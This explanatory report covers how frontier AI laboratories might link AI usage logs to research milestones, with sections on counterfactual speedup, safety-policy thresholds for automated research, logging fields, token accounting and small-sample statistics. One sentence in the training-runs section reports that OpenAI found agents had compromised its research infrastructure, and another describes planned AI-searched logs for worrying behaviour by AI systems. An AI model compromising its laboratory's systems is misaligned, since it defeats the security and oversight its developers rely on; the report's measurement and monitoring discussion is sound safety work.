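# Linking AI usage logs to research milestones inside frontier AI laboratories

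## What is being linked, and why laboratories and outsiders want to know

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers now hand much of their daily work to these models. Usage logs, also called telemetry, automatically record who or what called a model, when, for how long, at what cost and for what task. The laboratories also keep records of the research itself, including experiments, the training of new models and changes that end up in a product. Some of these entries mark research milestones, which are countable events with written definitions, such as the completion of an experiment. A linked record connects a milestone to the AI use, people and computing power that went into it. Collecting many linked records is one way to study how much AI speeds up AI research.

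Neither usage logs nor research records alone can show how much AI contributed to a research advance. A laboratory can see from its usage logs that a researcher's AI tools ran all night, but not whether that produced any results. Its research records show that a model improved, but not how much AI went into the improvement. Even after someone links the two, it will still be hard to tell whether the improvement would have happened anyway.

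### From an idea to a released model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, and the supervision of training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). A single improvement usually involves both, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training data contained fewer near-duplicate pages. At this point, the only record of the idea may be a chat message or a line in a planning document, or there may be no record at all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats coming up with ideas and ranking them as a separate stage of research, before designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This stage also leaves the fewest records, since an idea from a corridor conversation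 has no timestamp.

Next, someone has to write the code that finds and removes the duplicates. The researcher may write it or give the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps, alone or through further agents it starts. A session is one continuous piece of work by such an agent, including its instructions, actions and result. The usage log records when the session started and ended and how many tokens it used. Tokens are small units of text, often parts of words, that companies use to measure and price model use. Once a reviewer (a person or another AI system) has accepted the code, the researcher merges it, which means adding it to the code that the whole laboratory works from. Merged code is well documented, because version-control software records who merged what, when, and how many lines changed.

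To test the filtered data, the researcher trains two small models, identical except that only one uses it, and compares their scores. A training run turns data and computing power into a model, and an experiment is often just a small training run. The scheduler, the software that assigns the laboratory's chips to jobs, logs who launched each job, how many chips it used and for how long. A tracking tool keeps the settings and scores. Compute records like these can be used to answer fairly detailed questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training workloads it analysed, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

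If the gain holds at larger sizes, the team adds the filter to the main training recipe, which is the data, settings and code that the laboratory uses to train its next large model. The filter is now an adopted change, and the edit to the recipe has a name and a date. The large training run can use a big share of the company's chips for weeks or months. It produces saved copies of the model, error curves and a log of crashes and repairs. After further training and safety tests, the laboratory releases the model with a version number that someone can trace back to a recipe.

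Every step has to work, and OpenAI, describing a similar route, said that a failure at any part can constrain the entire loop. This complicates measurement because AI help is spread unevenly across the steps. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, and found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Both the usage log and the research records therefore contain little about deciding what to do.

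### Usage, activity, results and pace

A hypothetical laboratory has 200 researchers, who completed 3,000 experiments last quarter and 4,000 this quarter. This quarter the laboratory also adopted 40 changes, 10 of which are in the model it has released. How much faster is its research going?

AI usage, measured in tokens, agent hours or dollars, is an input to research, though people are tempted to treat it as a measure of progress. It has grown enormously, and by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay. But usage can grow without progress, because an agent that retries a broken test all night also consumes tokens.

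Activity is what people and agents do with that input, such as merging code and running experiments. In the invented laboratory, it rose by a third, from 15 experiments per researcher to 20. Real laboratories have published much larger rises. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, rising along with adoption of its coding agent, Codex. But its supply of compute also grew a great deal over the same period, as OpenAI noted, and more compute would raise the number of experiments even if nobody used an agent.

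Research results are the findings and improvements that survive testing. The invented laboratory adopted 40 changes from 4,000 experiments, or one per hundred. If it also adopted 40 last quarter, the extra thousand experiments did not increase the number of adopted changes. People may have tested weaker ideas because experiments were easy to run, or good ideas may still be waiting for a larger test. The count also gives equal weight to a change that cuts the cost of training by a tenth and one that cuts it by a thousandth.

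The pace of progress is how fast the laboratory's models become more capable, and no figure given so far for the invented laboratory measures it. Forty small changes can improve a model less than five large ones, and 30 of the 40 are not in the released model. OpenAI expects the pace to lag behind its counts of code and experiments. It reasons that as agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining tasks fill more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

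### Faster than what

To claim that research is faster because of AI is to compare the laboratory with a counterfactual that nobody has observed: the same quarter, staff and chips, but no AI. Last quarter's 3,000 experiments are a poor substitute, since the researchers used AI then too and the laboratory may have bought chips since. Suppose the scheduler's log has 4,000 entries for this quarter. That total would be the same whether AI added 200 experiments to the 3,800 the laboratory would have run anyway with its new chips, or doubled the count from 2,000.

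Estimates of AI's effect also depend on the choice of counterfactual, which differs between published figures. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The condition about projects matters because AI is also used for work that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without AI, nobody would have spent four years on this and the errors would have remained, so counting the fixes as four years saved overstates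 the time AI saved.

Two factors are often called "speedup", and both are defined relative to a counterfactual. Researcher uplift is the factor by which *all* of a researcher's activities would have to speed up to match the benefit of AI. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the same work takes 0.5/5 + 0.5 = 0.6 of a week, so the uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

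Research speedup is the factor by which AI speeds up the whole laboratory's progress, given its compute and other limits. If all 200 researchers had an uplift of 1.7 but their experiments were already waiting for chips, the research speedup would be smaller than 1.7, possibly much smaller.

### The thresholds in company safety policies

A laboratory might want these numbers to decide how much to spend on chips and how much on staff. A more pressing reason is that companies have made AI-accelerated research a danger threshold in their safety policies. They worry that if AI speeds up the development of better AI, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can test or secure them.

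Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research that can be met in two ways. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the first is a set of models that could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic must compare this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing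 trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a given amount of compute yields) also grows threefold, for a ninefold gain in all. Because such gains multiply, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. It follows that a laboratory whose compute still grows only threefold would need a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to reach the threshold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so its research would have to go about three times as fast, rather than twice.

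This threshold concerns the pace of progress. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers could take to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic (2026) ruled out this reading in an April revision, explained in the policy's version history. The reason, given in a footnote to the current text, is that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its rate. A survey in which every researcher reported a twofold uplift would therefore not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

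OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to their 2024 baseline. This threshold is close to a statement about researcher uplift, and reaching it obliges the company to tighten its security. Critical means fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", and its lagging indicator is a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

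That wording dates from April 2025 and may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical level's fivefold speedup is too lax next to Anthropic's doubling, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that the framework defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". The complaint about definitions seems right, and it matters for linking records because nobody can time a generation without knowing what counts as one. The comparison of five with two is shakier because the baselines differ, and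 because OpenAI's line requires a halt while Anthropic's requires a programme of security work, alignment tests and reporting. The post proposes a halt when an independent body judges that a model has even odds of completing tasks that take a person two months. An outsider could check that without internal records, but the test would measure the model's abilities rather than its effect on the laboratory's research.

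Anthropic's response includes more logging. At the threshold, it plans to centralise logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The logs are meant for security, but much of the same material would also be useful for linking AI usage to research milestones.

People outside the companies mostly have to rely on benchmarks, standard tests of what models can do. Chan and colleagues consider benchmarks a weak guide to real automation because they concentrate on software engineering and leave out the difficulty of fitting a tool into actual work. Benchmarks also don't show whether human review is keeping up with the volume of AI-written output, or whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Officials need data on actual use to decide what companies must report and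 how much human involvement to require. Chan and colleagues accept that some of this data is too sensitive to publish, and suggest confidential reporting to governments or auditors.

Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and in an amendment of 10 November 2026 it declared the threshold met. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), this view was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. There is a sensible case for this rule, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant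 acceleration until after it had happened. One attraction of linked records is that they include adopted changes before the model containing those changes has benchmark scores.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, though. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could review the unredacted figures and calculate its own factor, 1.97. But as Zinner pointed out, Anthropic did not specify in its November determination which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR has seen more than the public has, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing the forecasts for future models.

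## Choosing research milestones that can be counted

A laboratory has to decide which research events to count before it can link usage logs to them. Events that are easy to count, such as code merges, happen often and soon after the work, but they are only loosely connected to better models. An improvement that reaches a released model is much stronger evidence of progress, but a laboratory may have only ten of those in a quarter, and they arrive months late. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". It lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research so that people can see which parts of the job a measurement leaves out. Countable milestones, like usage logs, leave out good decisions about what to work on.

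### Code, experiments and training runs

Merged code is the easiest milestone to count. The unit is usually the pull request, a bundle of edits submitted for review, and the lag between AI use and merge is hours or days. But a pull request can be anything from a spelling correction to a rewrite of the whole data pipeline. Counting lines of code is no better, which is why Anthropic distrusted the eightfold rise in its own line count.

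In a study of engineers working on Codex, Epoch AI weighted pull requests by having three AI models estimate the human effort in each one. The estimates ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order (correlations were 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale), but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. These weights can probably show whether this quarter's code represents more work than last quarter's, if the same model produces both sets of estimates. They are a poor basis for estimating how many hours of work AI replaced. They also give full weight to code for abandoned projects.

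Completed experiments are closer to research, and they lag the work by hours to weeks. OpenAI has tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and the figure rose through 2026 to a record in August. OpenAI's compute also grew, so it would help to see experiments per unit of compute as well. If only experiments per person had risen, the extra chips would be the obvious explanation.

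The denominator matters as well. The magazine Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's record as experiments "per researcher", which is different from experiments per *active experimenter*. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and some of them may never run an experiment. In the invented laboratory, experiments rose from 3,000 to 4,000, or from 15 to 20 for each of the 200 researchers. If only 150 people ran experiments last quarter and all 200 did so this quarter, the figure per active experimenter would be 20 both times, even if AI had enabled the other 50 to run their first experiments. OpenAI's notes on method define a researcher but not an active experimenter or an experiment, so outsiders can't tell how much this affects its record.

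Laboratories also log the training runs they launch. Many experiments are small training runs, so launches are a separate milestone only if the laboratory counts just the large ones. A large launch comes weeks or months after the ideas that went into it, and it shows that the laboratory committed compute, not that the model turned out well. A relaunch after a crash can look like a second run. The purpose of the runs can also change. Between 20 July and 6 August 2026, after OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, most of the chips it gave to reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.) A count of runs alone would not have distinguished these tests from other runs.

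### Adopted changes and released results

A laboratory usually adopts a change weeks or months after someone has the idea. Counting adopted changes excludes most failed ideas, but the count can still mislead if a team lowers its standard for adoption or splits one change into several.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a careful record of the changes, listing each with the time it saved. Fetching data in the background saved 1.5 seconds, and a faster way of updating the model saved half a second. One improvement on the list spans two pull requests, one of which also contains a different improvement, so counting pull requests would give the wrong number of changes. A laboratory also needs a minimum size for an adopted change, set above the normal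 variation between identical runs. Otherwise it will adopt some lucky results and count them as progress.

A laboratory can show what AI did only if it records failed changes as well as successful ones. Suppose the number of adopted changes doubles after researchers start using agents. If the number of attempts, including failures, also doubled, the agents made it easier to try changes. If the number of attempts stayed the same, people or agents got better at choosing which changes to try.

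Counting only the changes in a released model is stricter still, because these improvements have survived a full-scale training run. But the timing of the count depends on the release schedule. A change adopted in January may ship in March or September, and if the company holds a model back, the count for that quarter may be zero however well the research is going. Some of the 30 adopted changes missing from the invented laboratory's released model may ship in the next one.

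### Compute needed for a fixed performance

A count of forty changes doesn't show whether some of them overlap or cancel each other out. A laboratory can measure their combined effect by fixing a level of performance and finding how much compute it now needs to reach that level. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the yearly percentage reduction in compute, ideally for both training models and running them. If a given benchmark score takes half as much compute as last year, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues expect large, sustained gains in efficiency if AI is speeding up the discovery of better algorithms and data.

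A team inside a laboratory might make this measurement by training models with last year's recipe at several compute budgets and plotting their scores. It would then train a model with the new recipe and read off how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same score. The test might take days or weeks, but it measures improvements that built up over the whole year.

Some improvement in algorithmic efficiency is normal, so a laboratory needs a baseline for judging its own gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves. The estimates are about 8 months, 6 months and 7.5 months, which correspond to yearly gains of between 2.8-fold and fourfold. A laboratory that measured a fourfold gain in a year could call it ordinary or fast, depending on which estimate it picked. The 8-month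 figure comes from Epoch AI, which used data on 231 language models and had to separate the effect of efficiency from that of scale because the models had also been getting larger. A laboratory that still has its old training recipes can avoid much of this difficulty by running them again.

The answer also depends on the level of performance at which the models are compared. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports that Magic matched an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic then trained a stronger model for about $4 million and calculated that DeepSeek's recipe would have needed more than $100 million to match it, a ratio of at least 25. Its headline figure is "more than 10". All three figures can be true, but a laboratory that switched between them from one year to the next could show almost any trend.

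Small-scale tests can also misjudge the value of research for large models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model design improved it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also argue that work on model design contributed mainly by making much larger training runs possible, for example by preventing instability or memory shortages. A compute-efficiency test on small models would capture almost none of that contribution, though a frontier laboratory would struggle without it.

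### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the loss, also called log-perplexity.

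On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average probability that these models assigned to the correct token was 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

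Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have needed nearly seven years to get from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76.

The change is remarkable, but the date of the bend is weak evidence of when people did the work. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then benefited from everything at once. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as an established fact. If it is right, anyone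 who linked the fall in loss to the usage logs of early 2026 would credit coding agents with ideas that people had worked out in 2024 and 2025. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger runs.

Loss is also hard to compare between models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the score depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Magic largely avoids the problem by reporting loss per byte of text. Loss also depends on the training data, so Patel and Han used benchmarks to compare their models. A laboratory that trained on more code would probably get a lower loss on code without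 a matching gain elsewhere. OpenAI's test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss's biggest omission is everything that happens after pretraining. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so a laboratory that used loss as its only milestone would have recorded almost no progress in that time. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight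 frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading laboratories' closed models.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its earlier trend, while two indexes of capability have not. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which might explain the gap. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

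Loss is a practical measure for outsiders because two companies have now published it. Kaplan released Anthropic's curve on 4 December. Better measures may exist that outsiders can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors.

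### Writing the definition

Whatever a laboratory counts, it needs a definition that two people could apply to the same logs and get the same number. For experiments, the invented laboratory might write:

> An experiment is a set of runs that tests one written question. It starts when the scheduler assigns chips to the first run and ends when a person or agent records an answer. The runs must total at least 10 chip-hours. Repeats with the same settings, including restarts after a crash, belong to the original experiment. A negative answer counts. Runs that end without an answer go into a separate count of failures.

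The unit counted here is a question, because the number of runs is too easy to inflate. If an agent tests a data filter at twenty strengths, the scheduler logs twenty runs, but the researcher had one question. The end date determines which quarter an experiment belongs to, and the start date is needed later to find the AI sessions that contributed to it. Negative answers count because ruling out a bad idea is useful work. Failures are counted separately because a crashed run teaches the laboratory little about the idea, and agents can easily produce many of them. Counting an experiment as completed does not establish that it was valid. The same counts must be possible from logs that predate heavy agent use, or the laboratory will have no baseline.

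The minimum size addresses a more awkward problem, that AI changes what people call an experiment. When a run takes a researcher two days to set up, it makes sense to plan carefully and test several things together. When an agent can set it up in ten minutes, the researcher may as well try each thing separately, at a small scale, and see what happens. Experiments then become smaller and more numerous, even if the laboratory learns no more than before. If the invented laboratory used the same total compute for its 4,000 experiments as for last quarter's 3,000, the average experiment shrank by a quarter.

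Suppose its logs break down as follows, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour:

| Minimum size | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3,000 | 4,000 | +33% |
| 10 chip-hours | 2,000 | 2,100 | +5% |
| 1,000 chip-hours | 300 | 270 | −10% |

With a minimum of 10 chip-hours, nearly all of the growth disappears, and at 1,000 chip-hours the laboratory appears to have slowed down. Small experiments can still be useful, though. If an agent rules out a weak idea with 2 chip-hours, it saves someone from using 200 on it, and a minimum-compute rule hides this benefit. A minimum set in chip-hours also represents more computation over time, because newer chips do more in an hour, so a number of calculations would be a more stable unit. In practice, the best solution is probably to publish the count for several experiment sizes.

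The table also shows why the laboratory should fix its definition before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise, someone could choose the first row to report a speedup or the last row to reassure a regulator, and could defend either choice. If the definition has to change later, the laboratory can calculate results under both definitions for a few quarters, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the change.

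### When there are only ten results

Stricter definitions leave fewer events, and small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose the invented laboratory's released results arrive independently, at a steady average of 10 a quarter. The standard deviation of such a count is the square root of its average, here about 3. Even with no change in the pace of research, the laboratory would get fewer than 7 results or more than 13 in about one of every four quarters.

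Even a doubling from 10 results in one quarter to 20 in the next could be due to chance. If two quarters had the same underlying pace and 30 results between them, the split would be at least that uneven about one time in ten. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. For a 25 percent increase to exceed twice the standard deviation of the difference, the laboratory would need about 144 results before the increase and 180 after it. Starting from 10 results a quarter, that would take more than three and a half years on each side, and the laboratory's staff, chips and models would all have changed by then.

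Adopted changes have the same problem, even though they are more numerous. If the laboratory adopted 40 in each of two quarters, the underlying pace could still have fallen by a third or risen by half. These calculations are optimistic because they assume that results are independent. In practice, several arrive together when a company releases a model, and then there may be none for months. Experiments also come in batches, but with 4,000 of them the square-root rule gives a chance variation of only about 63, or less than 2 percent. Even if the true variation were several times larger, it would matter less than the choice between the rows of the table.

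## Recording how researchers use AI

A laboratory that knows when an experiment started and ended can look up the AI sessions that contributed to it, if its usage log is detailed enough. Coding agents already record much of the necessary data, such as token counts and running times. A session's purpose and whether it succeeded are harder to record, because a person, or more often another AI model, has to read the session and judge them.

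### What to log

Take the researcher who asked an agent to write a filter for near-duplicate pages. A useful record of that session might be:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Session | ID number, start and end times |
| Started by | A named researcher, at the keyboard |
| Model | Exact version that answered, effort setting "high" |
| Tokens | 200,000 new input, 1,800,000 cached input, 40,000 output |
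| Price | $2.90 at that day's list prices |
| Running time | 20 agent-minutes |
| Agents | One parent and two children, at most three at once |
| Human interventions | One correction, no interruptions |
| Task | Build (research code) |
| Outcome | Succeeded, tests passed |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export most of this, but even the first few fields have gaps. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, a session includes the developer's identity if they sign in with a Claude account. If the software calls the model with only an access key, the log has just an installation ID and a session ID. When staff call Claude from a shared Slack channel, it works under a single identity for the whole organisation. A laboratory has to fill in the missing names itself, or this work will be missing from its per-person figures. Scheduled jobs run without a researcher present, so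 they need a service account and a team that owns it.

The model field should contain the name of the model that answered, which isn't always the one the researcher asked for. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for AI telemetry, has separate entries for the requested model and the one that answered.

Logs need to link each child agent to the parent that started it. Without that link, a request that started ten children could look like eleven separate pieces of work. In Anthropic's system, a child's records nest under its parent's, so the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when an agent opens new sessions, the prompts it writes can look as if a person had typed them. A check of 100 prompts from METR's most advanced user found no obvious cases of this.

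METR also needed to know how long people had worked with their agents. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, divided each day into ten-minute windows, and counted the windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several sessions. This is less intrusive than recording people's screens, but it misses long stretches of reading.

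Logs can easily undercount how often users intervene. Claude Code logs whether the user accepted or rejected an edit, but an acceptance can come from a setting that approves edits automatically. Users also make most of their objections in ordinary chat messages. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected in the chat in another 45.7 percent, so a log of interruptions alone would have missed about nine-tenths of these interventions.

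### Tokens, dollars, agent days and sessions

Agents resend much of the conversation to the model at every step. Providers store the repeated part in a cache and charge less for reading it again, so measured AI use depends on how you count these cached tokens. Claude Code's "input" count excludes them, while OpenTelemetry's standard count includes them.

Suppose a team in the invented laboratory gives its agents 1,000 similar tasks in spring and 1,500 in summer. Each task takes 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. New input costs $5 per million tokens, cached input $0.50 and output $25. In spring the team doesn't use the cache, so a task costs 2 × $5 + 0.04 × $25 = $11. In summer, 1.8 million of each task's input tokens come from the cache, and the cost falls to 0.2 × $5 + 1.8 × $0.50 + 0.04 × $25 = $2.90 (ignoring any charge for writing to the cache). A faster version of the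 model also cuts the running time per task from 30 minutes to 20, and researchers start putting three tasks in each session instead of one.

| Measure | Spring | Summer | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Spending at list prices | $11,000 | $4,350 | −60% |
| Input tokens, with cached | 2.0 billion | 3.0 billion | +50% |
| Input tokens, without cached | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | −85% |
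| Agent working days of 8 hours | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |

The agents did 50% more work, but AI use rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the unit of measurement. Total input tokens match the work here only because the tasks in this made-up example are the same size and need the same number of tokens.

 The match would break if a new model reasoned at greater length, or if its tokenizer cut the same text into more pieces.

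The relationship between token use and committed code would also change if people changed how they work. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent writes more than 99 percent of the committed code. These sessions used a median of 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines, about three times as many as in sessions where the person and agent both wrote code. Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. In a laboratory with the same trend, token use could rise steeply without any increase in committed code.

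The best protection is to store the raw token counts by type and model, so that the laboratory can recalculate any unit later. It can then price every quarter's usage from one fixed list, as economists do when they compare output at constant prices. Fixed prices remove the effect of a price cut but not the effect of caching, and somebody still has to choose prices for models newer than the list. The log should also include the version of the logging software. Earlier versions of Claude Code counted some streamed responses more than once, so Anthropic's fix would have looked like a fall in usage.

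### OpenAI's figures

The most detailed usage figures from a frontier laboratory are those OpenAI published in September 2026. In mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The investor Tunguz put the median at $14 a day in late March. Unless OpenAI held prices fixed, some of the rise in the median could come from a switch to more expensive models, though that seems unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase.

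Fortune described the $600 as computing costs, but the figure is calculated at list prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. The two figures also imply that the top tenth of researchers account for more than twice as much use as the entire bottom half, so a total or an average mostly reflects the heavy users.

OpenAI's broad definition of "researcher" also affects the median, because managers and infrastructure staff may use agents quite differently from people who run experiments. The figures cover most of the organisation's agent use but miss some because the tools keep changing. If OpenAI adds a missing tool to its log, measured use will rise even if actual use stays the same.

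The research organisation as a whole used 3.1 agent working days for every human working day. Before June 2026 the ratio was below one. A working day here is eight hours, so 3.1 of them is about 25 hours of agent running time, or roughly one agent running around the clock. The ratio measures running time rather than output, so a slower model would raise it even if the agents got no more done.

OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once. It uses each researcher's peak for the day and includes agents started by other agents. METR averaged over the time when at least one session was active, and found an average of 2.74 agents for its heaviest user and between 1.07 and 1.57 for the other six. A single request that briefly started four subagents would put a researcher in OpenAI's four-or-more group for that day but barely change METR's average.

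### Sorting sessions by task

Epoch AI designed its six-phase scheme partly for sorting internal usage logs. The phases are:

- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications
- **Build:** code and datasets
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployment and outside work
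- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions

Each phase has subdivisions. "Run", for example, separates watching over training runs from keeping the chips healthy and keeping released models online.

A laboratory can sort a log by giving a model each transcript with written definitions of the categories and having it pick one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using nine categories of its own. Automatic telemetry showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports those labels, but telemetry can't show whether a conversation was design or analysis. People also disagree about such labels. Two of the *SWE-chat* researchers independently sorted 90 prompts by intent and agreed on 76 percent.

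OpenAI applied Epoch AI's scheme to tokens rather than sessions. In January 2026, most of the tokens went to research and infrastructure code. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. A decline over the year in posts to one of OpenAI's main internal help channels supports the finding about technical help. The posts apparently did not move to another channel staffed by people.

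Token counts understate the role of decisions, because a researcher can abandon a project in one sentence, while the code for a data filter may run to thousands of lines. The minimal share of planning in OpenAI's log is therefore weak evidence about how much agents influence decisions. Epoch AI's scheme also includes a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement), which would help to distinguish phases where agents write a lot from phases where they are in charge. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. Its task list also reflects how people do research now, so it could miss work that AI systems do in a different way.

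### Judging whether a session succeeded

Both laboratories use AI judges, models that read and grade sessions. Anthropic found that Claude Code succeeded in 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if the agent clearly accomplished the user's tasks without needing corrections. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. If researchers respond to a better model by giving it harder problems, the rate may fall.

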